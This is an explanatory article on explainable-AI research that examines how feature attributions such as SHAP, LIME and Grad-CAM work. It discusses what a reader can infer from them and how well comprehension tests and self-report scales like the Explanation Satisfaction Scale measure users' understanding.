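# Measuring Whether Users Understand Feature-Attribution Explanations: Comprehension Tests and Self-Report Scales

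## Feature attributions and what it means to understand one

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of these models involve calculations too large for anyone to follow, so researchers often explain an output from the outside, after the model has produced it. One of the most common explanations of this kind is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. A feature is a single part of the input, such as a pixel, a word, a point in a time series, or a column of a table.

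Software displays attribution scores differently depending on the data. For a table, it usually draws one bar per column, pointing right if the feature raised the output and left if it lowered it. For text, it colours the words. For an image or a time series, it lays colour over the picture or curve, and researchers call the result an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the implicit promise is that people who see what a model relies on will understand how it produces its output. Researchers test this by giving people tasks with known right answers or by asking them to rate their own understanding. Both methods require some idea of what there is to understand.

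### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants with this formula:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 8 × missed payments

The average applicant has an income of 50 and one missed payment, and so scores 40 + 25 − 8 = 57. Ana has an income of 60 and three missed payments. Ben has an income of 90 and one missed payment.

| Applicant | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to missed payments |
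|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 46 | +5 | −16 |
| Ben | 77 | +20 | 0 |

Each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between Ana's value and the average. Her income is 10 above average and has a weight of 0.5, so its attribution is +5. She has two more missed payments than average, and the weight is −8, so the attribution is −16. The two attributions add up to −11, which is the difference between the average score of 57 and Ana's score of 46.

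This is what SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives for a linear model, assuming the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their corollary for linear models gives the formula's constant, 40 here, as the starting value. That can't be right, because 40 + 5 − 16 is 29, which is not the model's prediction. The scores sum to the prediction only when added to the average prediction, which is the base value Lundberg and Lee use elsewhere in the paper.

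### How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM produce the scores

Most models don't simply add up separate feature effects, so a feature's contribution depends on which other features the model already has. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values and come from cooperative game theory.

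A lecture in SLDS LMU's university course *Interpretable Machine Learning* works through an example of this for a model with temperature, humidity and wind speed as inputs. The average prediction is 4,515. Humidity raises the expected prediction by 120 if it comes first and by 91 if it comes straight after wind speed, but lowers it by 27 straight after temperature and by 50 if it comes last. The weighted average is +34. Temperature gets −1,654 and wind speed −323, which brings the total to the actual prediction of 2,573, apart from rounding. The chart shows only the +34 for humidity, so a reader can't tell that humidity lowered the prediction in half of the orderings.

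*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, with random words removed or patches of the image greyed out, and records the model's output for each. LIME then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the feature scores. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

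Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through successive layers of small filters. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) measure how strongly the score for one class responds to each filter's output map in the last convolutional layer. They then add the maps together, weighted by those responses, and set negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they describe, which the software stretches to cover the image.

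A score means something different under each method. A SHAP bar measures distance from an average prediction, while a LIME weight estimates what happens when a word or patch is removed. On a Grad-CAM map, a cold patch may be irrelevant to the class or may count against it, because the method discards negative evidence. The maps also look different. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* that Grad-CAM shades an image from cold to warm colours, whereas LIME cuts out and highlights whole sections.

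### What a reader may infer from one chart

From Ana's chart, a careful reader can conclude that she scored 11 points below average and that, relative to the average applicant, her missed payments account for −16 points and her income for +5. These values depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared Ana only with people who had missed three payments on average, her −16 would become 0 without any change to the model.

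The bars in an applicant's chart don't show how important each feature is across all applicants. Ben's bar for missed payments is 0 because he has the average number of them, yet the formula takes 8 points from everyone for every missed payment. Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. Ribeiro and colleagues warned when they introduced LIME that features that are important globally may not be important locally, and vice versa.

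The bars also don't show how changing a feature would change the score. One more missed payment would lower Ben's score by 8 points, even though his attribution for missed payments is 0. An applicant with no missed payments would get +8 for that feature, even though more missed payments lower the score. A reader who knew that the model was linear, and knew the averages, could divide Ana's −16 by the two missed payments she has above the average and get the true effect of −8 points per missed payment. This wouldn't work for Ben, because he has the average number of missed payments.

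Even that repair is unavailable for non-linear models. Suppose the lender changes the formula so that income above 90 earns no further points, and no past applicant earned more than 90. Every chart stays the same, including Ben's +20. But a raise of 10, which would have earned Ben 5 more points under the old formula, now earns him none.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that, like SHAP, satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a comparison set. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who has only these scores cannot in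 general beat random guessing about whether raising a feature will raise the output, or whether the output responds to small changes in that feature at all. As in Ben's case, this is because any set of scores fits infinitely many models that behave differently near the input.

This is a worst-case result over all models of that flexibility, so it doesn't rule out every inference about every model, though Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite an example of people drawing the inference in practice, in which researchers studying clinical trials concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

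A reader also can't tell from the bars alone whether the model is right. Ana's bars would add up to 46 even if that were a poor forecast of whether she will repay. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism class. Readers could tell from the explanation that the model was bad only if they already knew that the word "Posting" doesn't indicate atheism.

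An explanation's correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is a separate matter. It is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output. The explanation of the credit formula is perfectly correct, as anyone can confirm by checking the bars against the formula. LIME's weighted sum is an approximation and may be a bad one, and Baer and colleagues point out that users ordinarily cannot verify it.

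### Three things that studies call understanding

Someone who claims that "users understood the explanation" may mean that the users read it correctly, that they know how the model behaves, or that they feel they understand.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, divide reading a chart correctly into grasping the information it conveys and noticing what it leaves unspecified. They hold that genuine understanding takes both. A reader who reports that Ben's income added 20 points, but also concludes that the model ignores missed payments, has grasped the information without noticing that the chart doesn't specify whether the model uses missed payments.

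Knowing how the model behaves takes more than reading a chart correctly. A researcher might test it by showing people a new applicant and asking for the model's score, a task known as forward simulation. Reading Ana's chart perfectly isn't enough to do this. A reader who also has Ben's chart can work out the whole formula, but only by guessing that the model is linear, which neither chart shows. An income of 60 earns +5 and an income of 90 earns +20, so each extra thousand adds half a point, and the same arithmetic works for missed payments. Conversely, a loan officer with years of experience may predict the model's scores well without ever having looked at an attribution.

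These two senses differ most when the explanation is incorrect, because reading it accurately then leads to a false belief about the model. Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern a simulated classifier used, and in some conditions deliberately shifted the highlighting away from the part of the curve that mattered. A participant could describe the highlighted part accurately and still be wrong about the classifier, and the coders marked such answers as incorrect.

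Perceived understanding is the feeling of understanding that people report when researchers ask them to rate it, often with items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Demonstrated understanding is what people can do on a task with a known right answer. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted their measures by the same distinction. They list 22 papers under subjective understanding and 25 under objective understanding, with nine in both groups. Overall, they found that explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding and mixed effects on objective understanding. Most of those papers measured only one of the two, so the contrast comes largely from comparing different studies with different participants.

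### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose that researchers set that question aside and look at what a person can do. They found that philosophy, cognitive psychology, education research and human factors research all tie understanding to abilities, and they group those abilities into six clusters. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters also apply to the credit model.

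| Ability | What it would look like with the credit model |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing that the bar marked −16 stands for points lost to missed payments |
| Assessing | Noticing that a score is unreasonable or rests on something improper |
| Predicting | Estimating the score of a new applicant |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would bring Ana to 57 |
| Explaining | Telling Ana in one's own words why she scored 46 |
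| Designing | Specifying a scoring model that meets set requirements |

Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top, because some abilities tend to demand more than others. The order isn't strict. Someone might explain an output well but know too little about lending to judge whether it was appropriate. Not every explanation should aim for the top of the pyramid, either. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess one decision, while an auditor needs to predict whether the system's decisions will stay fair overall.

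One objection to assessing understanding through abilities is that a person may understand something but be unable to explain it, for instance because they lack the command of language. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but argue that they capture enough to be useful. Another objection is that people may seem to have an ability without understanding anything, by repeating an explanation by rote or making a lucky guess. For this they propose better tests, which ask people to reformulate the explanation or to predict a range of altered cases. They concede that abilities remain fallible proxies for anyone with a more demanding notion of understanding. But they argue that a valid evaluation should rule out self-reports as a measure of understanding, since a rating can't separate the sense of understanding from the ability.

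*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a stronger form of the second objection, arguing that a person may replicate a process step by step without understanding the phenomenon behind it. A clerk with the credit formula on a card could compute every score correctly without knowing why a missed payment lowers the score by 8 points. Whether the clerk's understanding is incomplete depends on what the clerk was meant to understand. The clerk knows exactly how the model behaves but not the reason for the formula, and no feature attribution gives that reason either.

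In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between enabledness, knowing how to do or decide something, and comprehension, knowing that something is so. Both range from shallow to deep. An experiment by Baer and colleagues gives some support for this kind of distinction. They gave 51 people fully correct explanations of the simulated classifier, and 23 of them predicted at least 16 of its 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern it used, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. A study that measured only prediction would have missed this difference. Some of the 11 who did not name the pattern may have known more than they could write down, though, because an abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words.

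Baer and colleagues therefore treat successful prediction as evidence of understanding rather than the whole of it, as Speith and colleagues intend. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, adopts the same abilities but makes a much stronger claim by defining understanding as having one or more of them. By that definition, Ana would understand her score as soon as she could tell what the bars stand for.

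### Levels of evaluation and some terms of measurement

Studies also differ in how closely they resemble real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as loan officers deciding on loans with the model's help. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, such as volunteers predicting scores for invented applicants. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes some property of the explanation, such as its correctness. They consider this last level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. Most comprehension tests for feature attributions are human-grounded.

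To score any such test, researchers need a ground truth, which is the known fact about the model or the explanation that they check an answer against. They also need to know the chance level, which is the average score a person would get by guessing. Baer and colleagues' participants chose between two classes that came up equally often, so the chance level was .50, or 10 right out of 20. About six in a hundred people who guessed would still get 14 or more right. The mix of right answers also matters, because if a model approves 80% of applicants, a person who always answers "approve" will be right 80% of the time.

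Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. If a short quiz ranks people one way on Monday and very differently on Tuesday, though nobody has learned anything in between, its reliability is low. Noise also weakens correlations, so a rating and a test may look unrelated simply because one of them is unreliable.

A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid, because people might rate their understanding the same way every week only because they are confident or diffident by temperament. Comprehension tests can also lack validity. Someone asked to predict how an image classifier will label a photograph of a dog can often succeed by recognizing the dog, in which case the score reflects the person's own ability to recognize objects more than their understanding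 of the model. Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves instead of pictures for this reason.

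## Rating scales and how far they have been validated

A comprehension test takes work to build because someone has to write the tasks and establish the right answers. Asking people whether they understand is quicker. Researchers do this with a self-report scale, which is a set of statements (Likert items) that people rate for agreement, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. The ratings measure perceived understanding. Most scale developers tested other properties of their scales but did not check whether the ratings also track demonstrated understanding.

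### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the most widely used scale of this kind. The paper defines satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system or process being explained to them. It distinguishes satisfaction, which users judge after working with the system and seeing its explanations, from the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers can judge with a checklist.

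From earlier psychological work they drew seven attributes of explanations, including sufficiency of detail, completeness and usefulness, and turned them into nine draft statements. They later dropped one. The other eight cover whether the explanation:

- is understandable to the person
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells the person how to use the system
- is useful to the person's goals
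- shows how accurate the system is
- lets the person judge when to trust it

Only the first of these matches the definition closely. Suppose Ana, the credit applicant from the worked example, disagrees that she understands her chart (2 out of 5) but agrees with the other seven statements (4 out of 5). Her average is 3.75, close to "agree", though by the definition she is not satisfied.

The wording of the first statement also matters. In the draft, people rated whether they understood the explanation. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) used "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." Ana could agree with the draft statement and disagree with the later one, because she can read her two bars without knowing how the model works.

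The dropped statement, which said that the explanation contained irrelevant details, confused many of the people who reviewed the draft. It was also the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation, so without it, someone who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets the same top score as someone who is fully satisfied.

### How the reviewers judged the statements

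Hoffman and colleagues gave the draft to people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and got 35 responses. Most respondents were computer scientists, engineers or other researchers, and three described themselves as psychologists. They marked each statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary; they did not rate an explanation.

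This procedure comes from Lawshe, who proposed the content validity ratio in 1975. For each item,

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of judges and nₑ is the number who mark the item essential. The ratio is +1 if all of them do, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Suppose that 20 of 35 judges call an item essential, 10 call it useful and 5 call it unnecessary. The ratio is (20 − 17.5) / 17.5, or +0.14, so the panel barely favours the item.

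Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" votes together with "essential" ones, which gives the same item 30 votes out of 35 and a ratio of +0.71. They report average ratios of 0.43 among judges with PhDs and 0.60 among computer scientists. Lawshe's own ratio can't be calculated from their figures because they don't report "essential" votes separately.

The pooled ratios are less impressive than they look. A ratio of 0.43 means that about 71% of the votes were for "essential" or "useful". Judges choosing among the three options at random would produce 67%, which is a ratio of 0.33. Hoffman and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.50 for the average ratio. The average for judges with PhDs was below that, but Hoffman and colleagues accepted it because their panel was relatively large.

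Even unanimous agreement on the panel would have shown only that experts consider the statements relevant to satisfaction. That is a reasonable first step in building a scale, but it doesn't show how users will answer or what users who give high ratings know.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

The next piece of evidence is a Cronbach's alpha of .86. Alpha is the most common statistic for the internal consistency of a scale, meaning how far people's answers to its items go up and down together. For a scale with M items,

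α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the variance of the totals is larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers conventionally accept values above .7.

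Suppose four people look at Ana's chart, rate three statements about it and then take a five-question quiz on how the credit model works.

| Reader | "I understand it" | "It is satisfying" | "It seems complete" | Total rating | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Emma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Finn | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The variances of the three items are 2.5, 2 and 2.5, which add up to 7. The variance of the totals is 17. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 7/17), or .88, which most researchers would call good. Yet the higher these readers rate their own understanding, the lower they score on the quiz. The formula for alpha doesn't include the quiz scores, so reversing their order would leave alpha at .88.

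A high alpha shows that the items have something in common. This could be knowledge of the model, but it could equally be a liking for the chart's design, optimism about technology or a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Each of these pushes all of a respondent's answers in the same direction, which raises alpha. This matters especially when all the statements in a scale are favourable.

Adding items of the same quality to a scale also raises alpha. Eight items with an average inter-item correlation of .43 give an alpha of about .86, and eighteen such items give about .93.

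It is also unclear whose answers produced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale's alpha of .86. Hoffman and colleagues never state which responses they analysed, but they report the figure directly after the judges' votes and before they describe any users. If they used the votes, alpha shows only that judges who considered one statement essential tended to consider the others essential too. They also report an average correlation between items of .71, which for eight items with similar variances implies an alpha of about .95 rather than .86.

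Later studies computed alpha from the ratings of actual users and found lower values. Newen and colleagues found .746 among 196 people who filled in a German translation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports .74 among 20 people who had used SHAP and two other explanation methods on models of tabular data. Both values are acceptable by the usual convention, and they are better evidence of consistent answers from users than the original figure is.

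### Eight volunteers and a verdict

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, using explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. A small group of experts wrote explanations they felt were good. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute then rated the explanations.

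The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people this large difference was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level. Hoffman and colleagues call it marginally significant and report F(1,6) = .455 with p < .08. An F of .455 corresponds to a p-value of about .5, while an F of 4.55 would give about .08, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The average of 42.75 is also impossible for eight items with a maximum of 5 each, which total at most 40. It would be possible with nine items, so the volunteers may have filled in the longer draft.

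Even if the result is real and the errors are typographical, it does not show that the ratings depend on whether an explanation is true. The bad texts lacked detail and were cluttered as well as partly wrong, and a reader who noticed none of the mistakes could have marked them down for the lack of detail. Comparing a correct explanation with a false one of the same length and polish would have been a better test. The researchers also did not ask the volunteers anything about cruise control or hurricanes afterwards.

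Hoffman and colleagues conclude from the judges' votes and this experiment that the scale "is valid". In the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues again describe their scales as based partly on their own psychometric evaluations and as ready for other researchers to use.

Other scale developers have largely accepted the validation of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, credit it with content, construct and discriminant validity, established with experts and in pilot studies. That description is generous, given that the evidence came from 35 sets of votes and eight volunteers. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, criticize the scale's scope rather than its validation. They object that it applies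 only to technologies that give explicit explanations, and that it treats completeness as a virtue although users don't always want a complete explanation.

A handout on test theory from James Madison University treats validity as a matter of degree, not something a test either has or lacks. Each interpretation and each use of a score needs its own support. There is some support for reading a score on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as a user's general opinion of an explanation, but the scale's validation provides none for reading it as evidence of what the user knows.

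### Later scales

Several newer scales are based on far more data. Wijekoon and colleagues designed the XEQ scale for whole interactions with a system, such as a chat in which a student asks a series of follow-up questions about a recommended course. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, had people rate a model's inputs, such as credit score or tumour stage. Hein and colleagues wrote one scale for how transparent users find a product and another for how transparent they think it should be.

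Two other scales are closer in purpose to the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller published the System Causability Scale in 2020, adapting it from a standard usability questionnaire. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (Vilone and Longo, 2023) presents a questionnaire on the quality of explanations.

| Scale | What people rate | Validation sample | Structure | Comparison with a test of understanding |
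|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | An explanation (8 items) | 35 judges, 8 volunteers | No factor analysis reported | None |
| System Causability Scale | The process of explanation (10 items) | One small medical pilot | None established | None |
| Vilone and Longo's questionnaire | An explanation (12 items) | A pilot, then a revised version | Examined with factor analysis | Compared with quantitative metrics instead |
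| XEQ | An interaction with a system (18 items) | 13 experts, 238 participants | One dominant factor, four proposed dimensions | None |
| Feature Understandability Scale | An input feature (8 or 9 items) | 1,440 participants | Two factors | None |
| TechTra | A product's transparency (10 items per scale) | 191, 23 and 73 participants | One component per scale | None |

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many different things a scale measures, by identifying groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. For the XEQ scale, Wijekoon and colleagues found one dominant factor. They also assigned every item to one of four dimensions: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. Each item was strongly related to its own dimension, but they did not report whether four dimensions describe the answers better than one. Someone who reads a high "learning" score as a sign of learning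 is therefore relying mainly on the dimension's name.

Of the 18 items, the statement that the experience improved the person's understanding of how the AI system works had the weakest correlation with the total score, at .62. The statement that the experience had answered all of the person's needs for explanation had the strongest, at .85. The total score is therefore a better guide to general satisfaction than to how well people feel they understand the system.

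In other respects the XEQ evidence is solid. Alpha was .96. Alpha doesn't measure stability over time, but when 35 of the students filled in the scale again after four weeks, their two scores correlated at .76. People who saw a deliberately poor version of a system rated it 58 out of 90 on average, compared with 71 for the good version. The poor versions offered less variety and fitted the user's questions and knowledge less well. Wijekoon and colleagues did not design them to be less correct, so the difference doesn't show that ratings respond to correctness.

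The Feature Understandability Scale has the largest sample and the most careful factor analysis. Each participant rated three of nine features. Rossberg and colleagues used half of the data to find the factors and the other half to confirm them, and two factors fitted much better than one. The first concerns the feature itself, with statements such as "I know what this feature measures." The second concerns whether the feature matters for the outcome and whether using it is fair, but these judgments are closer to opinions about lending or medicine than to understanding.

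Understanding the features matters for feature attributions, since someone who has never heard of a neoplasm can learn little from a bar labelled "neoplasm stage". But Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it adequately to someone else, and they never asked the participants to explain a feature. That check would have been easy, because a person who claims to know what total cholesterol measures can say what it is, and a researcher can mark the answer.

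Vilone and Longo looked for evidence outside the questionnaire by comparing the answers with a set of quantitative metrics. This comparison could show whether people give higher ratings to explanations that score better on those metrics, but not whether they had learned anything about the model.

Hein and colleagues are the most explicit about the limits of their scales. They write that the scales are not meant to determine whether a technology is actually transparent, and that researchers who want to know this need to ask questions about users' knowledge. One of their experiments illustrates why. In it, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot that guessed their age and identified a flower. The 34 people to whom the robot also explained how it did this rated its transparency 4.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.96 among the others.

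A hidden operator controlled the robot, and its guess was always the age that the participant had entered on a form, plus one year. So people rated the robot as more transparent after hearing about a process that had not taken place. The experiment succeeded for Hein and colleagues' purpose, which was to see whether the scale detects a change in design. It also shows that such ratings can rise without any gain in true beliefs about how the system works. Participants' attitudes to robots had a larger effect on the ratings than the explanation did.

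Many studies have people rate a single statement written for the occasion instead of using an established scale. Hein and colleagues grant that this is efficient but point out that such items suit only the study they were written for and haven't been thoroughly evaluated. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item because it measures how consistently people answer several items. To estimate the item's reliability, researchers would have to ask the same people again later. However, a single statement about understanding covers only understanding, while the average of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale also includes usefulness, accuracy and trust.

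### The case for asking people

Ratings are still useful for studying how people experience an explanation. Asking them is the direct way to find out, and no quiz can replace it, since someone may pass a test on a SHAP chart and still have found the chart exhausting. Speith and colleagues' objection to self-reports as a measure of understanding doesn't apply when the researcher wants to know whether people feel they understand.

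That sense has practical consequences. Hein and colleagues cite research linking perceived transparency to trust, a feeling of control and willingness to use a technology. They also cite research in which too much information overwhelmed people. If Ana finds her chart baffling, she probably won't use it to improve her next application, even if it is correct.

Ratings also show what people want to know, which developers may misjudge. In the robot experiment, participants cared most about how far they could trust the robot and what personal data it used (average ratings of 6.45 and 6.22 out of 7), and less about how it worked (5.26). Across their three studies, Hein and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much transparency people wanted and how much they felt they had.

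Rating scales also take less time and effort than comprehension tests. Eight or ten statements fit at the end of almost any study, and researchers don't have to establish a ground truth first. Even so, when Hein and colleagues showed their scales to 23 professionals who design and test products, four wanted something shorter, and one of these suggested a single item. It would be much harder to persuade such professionals to use a test with twenty prediction tasks.

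Researchers can also compare results across studies, because the statements stay the same. Newen and colleagues gave one group plain accuracy figures for a classifier and another group the same figures plus an elaborate map of where the classifier was uncertain. The two groups were about equally satisfied. Answers to open questions suggested that this was partly because some people found the map's background colours confusing, which is useful for a designer to know whatever the participants had understood. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to collect XEQ ratings for more than 100 systems, so that developers can see where a new one ranks. A short paper, *Position* (2020), accepts satisfaction ratings for one explanation or a few, but argues that evaluating large numbers of explanations requires better ways to judge the goodness of the explanations themselves.

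Comparing satisfaction ratings also requires similar raters. Half of Abarca and colleagues' 20 participants were new to machine learning and half were experts, and all of them used the same explanation tools. The novices tended to be more satisfied, while the experts found more fault with the level of detail and the completeness. The difference was only marginally significant in so small a group, but it gives a reason to doubt that satisfaction indicates knowledge, since the people who knew more about machine learning gave lower ratings. All participants managed to open the explanation dashboard, and 80% managed to generate and analyse a SHAP explanation, but Abarca and colleagues did not examine whether the people who succeeded were also the ones who felt satisfied.

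## Questions about what an explanation says and does not say

Someone can be satisfied with a chart and still have misread it. A reading test checks for this most directly, by asking questions about the chart itself. The correct answers come from the explanation, so a researcher can mark the test without knowing how the model works.

### Three questions about Ana's chart

In the credit example, Ana's chart has a bar of +5 for income and a bar of −16 for missed payments. A reading test could present these statements and ask whether each is true, false or impossible to infer from the chart.

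| Statement | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's missed payments moved her score further from the average than her income did. | True | The bars are 16 and 5 points long. |
| Ana's income lowered her score, compared with the average applicant's. | False | The bar for income is positive. |
| One more missed payment would lower Ana's score. | Cannot infer | The bars describe her current values, not what happens when they change. |

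The third statement is true of the model, since the formula subtracts 8 points for every missed payment. "Cannot infer" is still the right answer because the question is about what the chart supports. Such items are awkward to write because a participant who answers "true" may have misread the chart or may be relying on the common knowledge that lenders dislike missed payments. Test writers usually try to prevent the latter by asking participants to answer only from the explanation.

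The right answer also depends on what else the participants know. If the researcher has told them enough about the model to work out the 8 points, "cannot infer" is no longer correct.

Items of the third kind need a separate score. A cautious participant who answers "cannot infer" to everything gets only these items right, but could have the same total as someone who never suspects that information is missing and gets only these items wrong.

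### Deciding what to ask

Questions about stated information can be taken straight from the chart, but good questions about missing information are harder to find because any chart leaves out nearly everything. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists what ten types of explanation convey and what they leave unspecified. Four of these types appear below, each with a question about the credit model that a reader could not answer from that explanation alone.

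| Explanation | What it conveys | What it leaves unspecified | A "cannot infer" item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each feature's contribution to one prediction | Feature interactions, importance across all predictions | Missed payments matter more than income for most applicants. |
| Global feature importance | Each feature's overall importance | Importance for one prediction, feature interactions | Income affected Ben's score more than missed payments did. |
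| Partial dependence plot (a curve of the average output against one feature) | The feature's overall effect | Feature interactions, effects for individuals | One more missed payment would cost Ana 8 points. |
| Counterfactual explanation (the smallest change that would alter one prediction) | The change needed | How the same change affects other predictions | The raise that would bring Ana to 57 would also add 11 points to Ben's score. |

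Even this list is incomplete, because its row for feature attribution doesn't mention the effect of changing a feature. Xuan and colleagues discuss that gap elsewhere in the paper, using the example of a model of heart attack risk whose attributions are largest for cholesterol. A patient could conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough, when the smallest change that alters the prediction might be lower blood pressure combined with more exercise.

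They also argue that a warning label can't name every omission without overwhelming the reader. A test, too, can only sample the possible omissions. A sensible test writer picks the ones that people are likely to fill in for themselves, and has to study people to find out which those are.

### People who read the chart correctly and then read too much into it

Xuan, Small and colleagues designed their study around their distinction between understanding what an explanation states and noticing what it does not state. They showed 200 people four types of explanation: the model's structure, its decision surface (a map of its decisions), a counterfactual, and global feature importance. The models were transparent, so anyone with the right background could inspect how they worked.

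For global feature importance, 68% of participants correctly answered the question about information in the chart, but far fewer recognised that the chart did not contain the answer to the other question. Feature importance and decision surfaces were among the easiest of the four explanation types to understand, and participants were also exceptionally likely to read missing information into them. Participants often believed that a decision surface or a counterfactual showed how much each feature had contributed.

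Participants' confidence was a reasonable guide to whether they understood what the explanation stated, but not to whether they read too much into it. Those who read too much into feature importance were more confident in their answers than those who did not. A researcher who used low confidence to identify people who needed help with the chart would therefore have missed many who needed it most.

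The study used only one item of each kind per explanation, which limits the comparison between types. Feature importance could appear more misleading simply because its missing-information item was unusually tempting and the one for the model's structure was easy. Ruling this out would require several items of each kind. The broader finding, that people can read a chart correctly and still misjudge its limits, depends less on any one item, and a later study with more items replicated it.

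### How people fill the gaps

A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how the person reached it, so Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) began with interviews in *Explanation Navigator*. Their nine participants had all applied for a credit card before and had no formal training in machine learning. A neural network used six features to score applications for a higher credit limit on a scale of 0 to 100, and approved those that scored at least 50. The participants looked at an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31.

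Participants saw three explanations of Alex's predicted score in turn: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. After two minutes with each explanation, they answered four questions using only that explanation and said how they had reached their answers. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions.

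| Question | SHAP bars | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Supported | 7 of 9 inferred it anyway | 9 of 9 inferred it anyway |
| Did Alex's value of this feature help or hurt his score? | Supported | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would increasing this feature raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to get a score of 50? | 3 of 9 | Supported | Supported |

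All nine participants read the SHAP bars correctly when the bars contained the answer. When the bars didn't contain it, several participants made up a rule to get an answer. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, "their values were low and we need to increase them". That rule fails for Ana, whose missed payments count against her because she has too many.

With the ICE curves, everyone mistakenly took the size or shape of a curve as a sign of importance. A steep curve shows that changing the feature would change the score, but the current value may still have moved the score little from the average. For example, Ben's curve for missed payments would be steep even though his bar is 0.

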